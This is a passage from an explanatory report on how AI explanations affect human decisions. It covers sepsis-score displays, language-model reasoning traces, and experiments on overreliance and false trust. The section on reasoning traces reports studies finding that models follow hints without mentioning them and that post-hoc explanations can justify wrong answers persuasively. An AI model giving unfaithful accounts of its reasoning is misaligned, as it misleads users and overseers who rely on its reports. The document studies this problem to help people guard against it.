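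That risk is serious because a language model can write a convincing medical reason that played no part in the score. For example, it might attribute a patient's high score to a recent operation that wasn't an input to the scoring model. Meske and colleagues argue that an explanation may leave out detail but must never give a reason the underlying model doesn't support. They recommend that the system withhold any answer it can't verify or mark it as unverified. For a sepsis score, the chatbot could be limited to reasons drawn from the recorded inputs and their calculated effects, and software could check each number before the nurse sees it.

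The researchers also designed example screens, including a wound-care assistant with one button for immediate help and another for an explanation. They have not tested the screens with users, so the study shows what a few people would like from a dialogue but gives no evidence that such a dialogue improves their decisions.

Developers can also let users control how an explanation is produced. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* with 64 students in technical subjects. The students had 30 minutes to work out which of a model's several inputs, labelled only with letters, affected the result. To do this, they studied counterfactual examples, which are slightly changed cases that receive a different prediction.

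All the students could generate as many sets of examples as they liked. The settings that determined which inputs were likely to change stayed fixed for one group, while the software varied them at random for another. The last group set them with sliders and could exclude an input.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Settings chosen by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding score (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
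| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored more than those with fixed settings but understood the model no better, and the small differences in their understanding scores could easily be due to chance. The students with sliders also found the work more demanding and frustrating. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that these students put effort into operating the controls that they could have put into understanding the model.

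In the university-admissions experiment, by contrast, people understood a model better when they could change an applicant's details. But they could also see how the model treated applicants they had made up, while people with the fixed display could not. Kölmel and colleagues gave every group the same access to new examples, which suggests that the benefit in the admissions experiment came from the extra information rather than from having control. Their sliders also gave people less direct control, because moving them changed how the software searched for examples, not the case itself.

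The task was simple, with only five possible inputs, and most students did well on it, so control might help more with a complicated model. For now, a developer would do better to offer a few ready-made questions, such as "what changed since the last score?", than a panel of sliders.

### What a busy shift allows

The students had half an hour to study ten cases, but a nurse responding to an alert may have ten seconds, too little time to hold a conversation with the software or open three layers of explanation. The home-care staff whom Meske and colleagues observed tolerated more detail on quiet evening shifts, but wanted only the main point when they were busy. They often stopped reading long texts after the first sentence. One said that after ten shifts in a row, "I just go on autopilot."

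These remarks and observations come from six people, but they fit the pilot studies for the alien-rules experiments, in which time pressure made people much less accurate. Time pressure is a particular problem when nurses have to request information, because they are least likely to press a button when they are busiest, which may be when they most need a warning.

Showing a full explanation only when a case looks unusual can save nurses time, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a ward gets 1,000 alerts a month, and the explanation takes 20 seconds to read but matters for only 30 of them. Showing it every time would take up to about five and a half hours of nurses' time a month. If the software showed it only for cases that looked unusual, and picked out 27 of the 30 along with 50 others, nurses would spend about 26 minutes reading it but would miss it in three cases where it mattered.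 A hospital would have to judge whether three is acceptable.

A busy nurse may also want to read an explanation later. An "explain later" button would let her save the alert and look at it when the ward is quiet. This would be too late to affect her decision about that patient, but it could help her assess the next one.

### A schedule for a sepsis score

The schedule below combines these choices for nurses using a sepsis score. The times are estimates, and none of the studies cited here tested the whole sequence.

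| When | What the nurse gets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training before the first shift | The score's purpose, the patients the developers fitted it to, how often alerts are right, how many cases the score misses, and one clear rule for when to doubt it. She then practises on ten past patients, some with badly wrong scores. | 40 minutes |
| First two weeks | The three largest reasons appear automatically with each alert. | 8 seconds per alert |
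| End of the second week | A short session repeats the rule, using recent patients from her own ward, including some the score missed. | 15 minutes |
| Every alert after that | The score, the alert threshold and the instruction to check the patient. | A few seconds |
| A result is missing, or the patient is of a type absent from the training data | A warning beside the score, whether or not the score is above the threshold. | 2 seconds more |
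| On request | The three largest reasons and the total for the other inputs. Another press shows every input, and a link leads to the test results and the overall procedure. | Her choice |
| A quiet moment | The alerts she saved with "explain later". | Her choice |
| The developers change the model or the hospital changes the threshold | What changed, the new accuracy figures and two practice cases. | 5 minutes |

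Suppose an alert arrives at three in the morning for a patient whose score has risen to 41, one point above the threshold. The screen shows the score, the instruction to check him for sepsis, and a warning that his white blood cell count is not back yet. The nurse goes to his bedside. If he looks ill, she calls the doctor straight away and can open the reasons for the alert while she waits.

If he looks well, the score surprises her, so she presses the button once. It shows that his lactate and heart rate raised the score most and that his normal temperature lowered it. She remembers giving him paracetamol an hour ago, so she discounts the normal temperature. She calls the doctor and asks the laboratory to hurry the blood count.

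If the same patient had scored 36, there would have been no alert. The hospital should therefore also put the warning about the missing count on the ward's patient list, where she will see it without opening his record.

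## Showing a language model's written reasoning

A sepsis score is a number, so separate software has to calculate the reasons a nurse sees beside it. A language model can write pages of reasons in plain English along with its advice. Suppose a doctor asks the model what dose of a drug to give an 80 kg patient. Before answering, the model may write that the usual dose is 15 mg per kilogram, multiply 15 by 80 to get 1,200 mg, and then check the multiplication. This text is the reasoning trace, one of three kinds of text the doctor might take for the model's reasoning.

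| Text | Where it comes from | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before the answer. | Users of a few models, such as DeepSeek R1 |
| Summary of the trace | A model condenses the trace, often to a paragraph or two. | Users of most leading assistants |
| Explanation after the answer | A model that already has the answer writes an account of why it is right. | Anyone who asks the assistant "why?" |

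*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Users can't easily tell whether this text condenses the trace or whether a model wrote it afterwards to justify the answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also reports that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, so most users have no established way to check them.

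### Why a trace is not a record of the computation

A trace helps produce the model's answer, but it shows less of the model's inner workings than it appears to. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates each one from all the text so far, so anything in the trace can affect what follows. Each calculation consists of a huge number of multiplications by the model's weights, none of which appear in the text. Information can also pass straight from the question to the answer without appearing in the trace.

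Researchers call a trace faithful if it gives the real basis for the answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a faithful trace must contain everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing the trace must change the answer.

One common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. A doctor who writes "I suspect sepsis" in her question might therefore get what looks like an independent argument for sepsis.

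Another test checks whether the answer depends on each step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions. An unnecessary step may still be true, since a model can make the same point twice or answer an easy question without writing anything down. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found reasoning models more faithful than others, though that study used only one kind of hint.

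Even when a step matters, its wording may not reveal this. Du and colleagues stopped a model partway through a trace, let it continue many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the next step included. If $V$ is the share of matching answers before the step and $Q$ is the share after it, the step's importance is

$$A = Q - V$$

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference. The second led it to find a wrong sign in the position of one point, and the share of matching answers rose from 52% to 94%, so $A$ was 0.42. AI systems that read only the text were poor at identifying the important steps, and special training helped them much less with traces that ended in right answers than with those that ended in wrong ones. Du and colleagues did not test human readers. An essential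 step can also score near zero on their measure if the model would nearly always have written something equivalent.

A trace can still be useful as an argument. The doctor can check the patient's weight, look up the dose per kilogram and redo the multiplication. If all three are right and nothing important is missing, the dose is right, however the model arrived at it.

### Judging answers without being able to check them

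Palod and two co-authors tested what happens when readers can't check the steps. They recruited 125 high school graduates through Prolific and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves.

Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a fixed payment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

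- the answer alone
- the answer with the full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an explanation, written afterwards by another model, of why it was correct
- the answer with arguments, also written afterwards, both for and against it

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

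| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's table, people who saw the trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This does not support the abstract's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

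False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, yet Palod and colleagues even say in their introduction that traces significantly increased it. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who also saw the trace would accept about 75 right and 54 wrong ones, so 42% of those would be wrong. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same background.

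The later statistical analysis doesn't support the claim either. It compares every group with the one that saw arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone, and either difference could be due to chance. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate harmful effect of traces, since the true rate of accepting wrong answers with a trace could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 63%. Because the groups are small, the apparent benefit for right answers also needs to be confirmed in another study.

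The study does contain better evidence that traces can persuade people. After judging each answer, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached it. The published percentages imply that participants accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 11 of 49 when they didn't. However, some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

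These ratings were also a poor guide to where an explanation came from. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the trace only 56.5% of the time. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanation had never solved the problem. It had been given the answer and told to explain why that answer was correct.

### Arguments for and against an answer

The group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. They accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same as people who saw only the answer, but more of those they accepted were right. This suggests that the arguments against did not just make people more suspicious of every answer.

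However, this advantage is uncertain. For wrong answers, the statistical model showed a reliable difference only between showing both sides and showing the one-sided explanation, and a simpler comparison of those two groups' percentages could not rule out chance. Showing both sides also led to no more correct judgments than showing the trace. The AI was wrong half the time, so the arguments against its answers could often expose real mistakes. With a more accurate AI, those arguments would more often cast doubt on a right answer.

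The quality of the objections may matter too. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the arguments against it mostly list possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign. A reader who can't do calculus can't tell whether any of them occurred. For the drug dose, "the multiplication may be wrong" would be a weak objection, because the doctor can check it in seconds. "This dose assumes healthy kidneys, and there is no recent kidney test on file" would be more useful, because she could order the test.

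### The effort of reading a raw trace

Raw traces can be very long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions. Much of a trace can be repeated checking. In the paper's example of a trace for a question about dates in a medieval war, 88% of the steps went over or refined earlier work.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how readers experience four kinds of reasoning trace. They showed 100 people five questions about the timing of events, each with an answer and reasoning. One group of 25 read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, and another read summaries of those traces in under 100 words. A third group read explanations written after the answer, and the last read short traces that a program built by picking out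 the relevant facts.

Readers found the raw traces by far the hardest. They rated the mental demand of the raw traces at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries, 2.92 for the explanations and 2.31 for the program's traces. Frustration was 4.58 for the raw traces and no higher than 2.42 for the others. Readers rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for the raw traces and above 4 for the others.

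The researchers also compared the same four kinds of text as training material for smaller models, and the raw traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four. Text can therefore be good for training a model and still be unpleasant for a person to read.

The study didn't test whether readers of the easier texts made better decisions. In the exam-problem study, people who read the full trace judged answers at least as well as people who read its summary, although they were less likely to find what they read helpful.

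### Errors and tone

People can miss mistakes even in short, readable reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of one everyday moral situation, with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

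| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because readers have to think of something that isn't on the page. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Every participant had to answer a direct question about errors, so people reading in ordinary conditions would probably notice fewer.

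Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who read sound reasoning. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), so people may have approved of the reasoning because they liked the verdict. The topic probably encouraged this, since a moral question, unlike a question about drug dosage, has no answer to look up.

The researchers also varied the tone, with words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "clearly" and "without doubt" in others. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was cautious, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These rates appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the fall could be fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest when a step was missing. Tone made no reliable difference to trust or agreement, so a hospital that only surveyed its staff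 about trust would not discover that confident wording was making them less alert.

Using a second model as a checker is only a partial solution. Six models that checked the same reasoning caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions and did better on contradictions. An instruction to look specifically for missing steps raised the detection of omissions to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations. Missed omissions are a serious gap because omissions were the most common error in the unaltered model reasoning that the researchers examined.

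### Tools for finding a way through long traces

ReTrace, the tool built by Felder and colleagues, applies progressive disclosure to a trace. It splits the trace into numbered steps. A second language model then sorts the steps into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer) and writes a short summary of each phase. Users can click on a phase to see smaller groups of steps, and click on a group to see the original text. They can view the phases as blocks that fill the screen or as a timeline.

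Eighteen people tried both layouts and the raw text, with a different problem each time. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either layout, compared with 1 for the raw text. The blocks also reduced the median workload rating from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100. Seventeen participants preferred a ReTrace layout, and one compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". The time they took did not differ reliably.

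ReTrace did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 people judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to show a benefit. One was to work out how many clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second.

Some participants said that ReTrace made them more confident because they could see how the model got its result. ReTrace showed them a second model's account of the first model's trace, and the trace itself may be unfaithful. Keeping the original text one click away lets readers check the account against the trace, but they still can't check the trace against the first model's computation.

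Layout can affect how well people find mistakes in a model's written reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. But more structure doesn't always help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six written formats on 50 participants. More participants preferred a plan followed by its solution than any other format, yet people located the error only 57.1% of the time in that format, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step text.

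With the planned format, people also saw nonexistent errors more often, at 19.2% compared with 7.7%. That difference is much weaker evidence, because the percentages are consistent with just 5 and 2 false alarms out of 26. The solutions were only about four steps long, so plain text might lose its advantage in a trace with hundreds of steps.

### Readers who can check the steps and readers who can't

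Participants in the exam-problem study, before seeing each of the model's answers, said whether they could solve the problem themselves. The table shows how often they then judged the model's answer correctly.

| Could they solve it? | Answer alone | Trace | Summary | Explanation for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80% | 64% | 79% | 77% | 62% |
| Perhaps, with more time | 47% | 62% | 52% | 61% | 64% |
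| No | 47% | 59% | 57% | 51% | 57% |

Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these groups, some of which are small, so most differences between neighbouring columns mean little. People who already knew the answer seem to have needed no explanation. Those who couldn't solve the problem did somewhat better with a trace, a summary or both sides of the argument than with the answer alone. But even at best they were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

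A user who can't check the steps in a model's reasoning needs something from outside the model, such as a source to consult, the model's record on similar questions, or a person who can check the steps. For example, a patient who asks a model about her own dose can confirm her weight, but not that 15 mg per kilogram is right for her. It would be better to show her the strongest specific reason to doubt the answer and tell her to ask a pharmacist than to give her three pages of fluent reasoning.

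The doctor can use the steps, but she doesn't need the raw trace to do so. A few lines would be enough, with each fact linked to its source:

- Weight: 80 kg, from this morning's record.
- Dose: 15 mg per kilogram, from the hospital's drug guide.
- Total: 15 × 80 = 1,200 mg.
- Kidney function: no result in the past month.

The last line deals with omissions, the errors that readers miss most often. Ordinary software should produce this line by checking a fixed list of items, such as kidney function, allergies and other medicines, because a language model may leave the same fact out of both its answer and its explanation. The wording should be neutral, and the link to each source should open on the same screen.

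The full trace is more useful to the developers and to the people who investigate a wrong dose. They have time to read it, and it may show where the model picked up an incorrect weight. If the trace doesn't mention a remark in the doctor's question, they should rerun the question without that remark before ruling out the remark as the cause.

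## Testing whether the information improves decisions

After a hospital chooses what information to show beside a sepsis score, it has to test whether nurses make better decisions with that information than without it. Many evaluations measure something easier, such as whether nurses like the new screen.

### Four outcomes that can diverge

Satisfaction, meaning whether users like the information and say it helped, doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Decision quality depends on whether users' final decisions are right and how much harm the wrong ones do. People may like an explanation without understanding the model better, understand the model better without knowing when to rely on its advice, or know when to rely on it without making better decisions.

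In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. Of the participants who saw explanations written by an expert, 70% rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the explanations did not reliably make people's judgments more accurate. Understanding a model can also fail to improve decisions. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a small model's formula were better at predicting its output but no better at correcting its large mistakes, and were sometimes worse.

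### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe how people respond to a model's yes-or-no advice. Acceptance of right advice is the share of correct recommendations that the user follows. Acceptance of wrong advice, or overreliance, is the share of incorrect recommendations that the user follows. A test needs to measure both, because a nurse who agrees with every recommendation gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second.

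For advice in the form of a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a nurse thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, a model outputs 60%, and she changes her estimate to 50%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

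The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero, and it is erratic when the two are close. More importantly, it shows how much the advice influenced her, not whether it helped. With a weight of 0.75, the advice improved her estimate if the patient had sepsis and worsened it if he didn't. Researchers should therefore calculate the measure separately for good and bad advice.

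Someone can also rely on a model for good reasons and be unlucky. If a nurse is right 60% of the time and the model 80%, it is sensible for her to follow the model whenever she can't tell which of them is right, even though she will sometimes follow it into a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. The two acceptance rates measure only outcome-graded reliance.

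### A hundred yes-or-no decisions

An invented example shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. A model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 80 are right. Users who reject a wrong recommendation make the right decision, because there are only two options.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
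| Correct decisions | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 50% | 20% |

Users who see explanations make two more correct decisions but catch only a fifth of the model's errors instead of half. The share of accepted answers that are wrong, called false trust, rises from 13% to 17%.

Whether the explanations help depends first on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They prevent eight mistakes in which users reject good advice and cause six in which users accept bad advice. If a lender uses the model to send applications to one of two review teams, and either mistake wastes ten minutes, the explanations save 20 minutes per hundred applications. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when a nurse stops watching a patient with sepsis, the total harm rises from 62 units (12 + 5 × 10) to 84 (4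 + 5 × 16). The explanations reduce total harm only if accepting bad advice is less than a third more harmful than rejecting good advice.

The exchange also depends on the model staying as accurate as it was in the test. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ is the acceptance of right advice and $b$ is the acceptance of wrong advice, then

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

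If the two acceptance rates stay the same, the explanations improve overall accuracy only when the model is right more than 75% of the time. At a hospital where it is right 60% of the time, users would make 71 correct decisions out of 100 without explanations and 65 with them. Users who catch half of the model's errors provide some protection when it performs worse than expected, but users who catch only a fifth provide much less.

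With explanations, users are exactly as accurate as the model alone. If the hospital keeps a person in charge to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have removed most of the benefit of doing so.

The harm in this example is much easier to detect than the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 78% to 80%, a hospital would need about 6,500 decisions with each version of the screen. To detect the fall in errors caught, it would need only about 40 wrong recommendations per version. Both figures assume independent decisions, so the hospital would need more if each nurse made several.

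### The comparisons a test needs

A test should compare decisions made by people who have no model, people who see only its recommendation, and people who see the recommendation with the added information. Comparing the first two groups shows how much the recommendation improves decisions, and comparing the last two shows how much the added information improves them further.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues reported a test of this kind in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). They recruited 300 people online, and each judged 50 cases, predicting either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. Some participants had no help from an AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and the rest saw both the prediction and a short rule explaining it.

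On the income task, both groups with AI help did better than the group without it. The difference between the group that saw only the AI's prediction and the group that also saw an explanation could easily have been due to chance. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ reliably from each other. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could have wrongly concluded that explanations improved decisions. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI, and ten of them had seen no explanation.

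A test also needs enough wrong recommendations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from a study that included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often looks like an improvement.

Researchers can also test whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then after seeing a model's dose, and again after seeing its explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the reasons and their effects in the explanation. If clinicians are just as willing to follow the model's advice when its explanation has been shuffled, they are probably not using the reasons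 to check the advice.

### Revealing the prediction and explanation in stages

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a similar staged design with 27 students, who solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer, saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the AI's output.

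| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy. A researcher who had compared only the first and last stages might have credited the explanation with the whole improvement.

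The staged design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice. Students who were very confident in their first answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 36% of the time, compared with 82% for the least confident students. In a real job, they might have looked at the AI's answer before forming their own. The last stage also gave them more time to think, so the explanation might not account for all of their extra confidence.

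Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 100 students in five groups of 20. Those with no AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of these four groups, including the one that saw only predictions, did reliably better than the others. But with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Explanations that increase agreement

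Many experiments before 2020 seemed to show that explanations help, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often, even a meaningless explanation, would have raised their accuracy.

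To keep the AI from having an advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which it was about as accurate as people. They tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced its answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't reliably help on the other two tasks either.

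Participants who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, they were less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy to judge for themselves, so participants may have learned to distrust it.

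*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no sign that explanations written by language models improve decisions, even though they can be more persuasive than a few highlighted words. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations meant to persuade, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

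### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer. A user can accept the answer without effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as long as solving the problem, the explanation gives the user no new reason to make the effort.

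The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, showing people the AI's path made no reliable difference to how often they accepted its wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. Checking whether the path went through a wall was much quicker than solving the maze.

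The form of the explanation mattered too. When it gave the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did without any explanation. When it highlighted the path and turned it blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

People also checked more when mistakes cost them more. In one experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Someone who accepted every answer from an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time would lose an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. The average loss also shrinks as a model gets more accurate, which suggests that people have less reason to check, so explanations of very accurate models may have to be even easier to use.

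Fok argues that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This fits most of the failures. For example, to check highlighted words in a beer review, a person still has to read the review, and by then they can judge it without help.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A feature attribution for a sepsis score looks the same whether the score is right or wrong. A nurse who reads that lactate raised the score still has to examine the patient to find out whether he has sepsis. But she can confirm in seconds that a blood result is missing, which gives her a specific reason to doubt the score.

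An explanation can also help by telling the user something they don't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments. When people had to spot deceptive text, all three types of explanation improved their decisions. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they could already work out, so they could not improve decisions much. The researchers suggest testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information people lack.

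### Using one's own knowledge to catch mistakes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI's predictions. Participants overruled the AI mainly because they already had a strong opinion about the answer, saw that the AI had given weight to something irrelevant, or knew of a limit that made it unreliable in that case.

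Feature attributions increased overreliance in this study. Showing two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer, reduced it. The sample was small, and the child-welfare screeners in Colorado had good reasons for not wanting to judge one family by another. Still, a mistake on a similar case is direct evidence that the model may be wrong again, whereas an attribution describes only how it reached its answer.

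Cohen and colleagues' last experiment is harder to explain. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from an AI that answered six of them correctly.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
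| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations did far better than the other groups and beat the AI's 60% accuracy. They accepted more good advice and corrected more bad advice, which is a better result than in the invented example. The evidence on corrections is less certain than that on accuracy, because the paper gives identical test statistics for both, and one set was probably copied by mistake.

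The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study and didn't reliably help in either experiment. Bansal's team had written a logical argument for each wrong answer, which may have made the mistakes harder to spot. A language model's argument for its own wrong answer may contain a gap that a student can find by comparing the argument with the question. But Cohen and colleagues didn't test this possibility, and each group had only 20 students. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

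### Clinicians and a biased model

A randomised trial published in 2023 tested whether explanations protect professionals from a bad model. The 457 participating clinicians, from 13 US states, included hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

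Each clinician first saw two patients without a model, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
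| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions much more than the standard model helped them. Explanations seemed to reduce the harm by about two points, but this could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost three points worse to seven points better. Even a seven-point improvement would have left clinicians worse off than with no model.

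Some explanations should have revealed the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician knows that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but to use that knowledge she has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that the model relied on it, and conclude that its prediction is unreliable. Jabbour, one of the researchers, said that explanation tools still need a lot of work before clinicians can understand why a model made a prediction. A plain warning such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would have been easier to act on.

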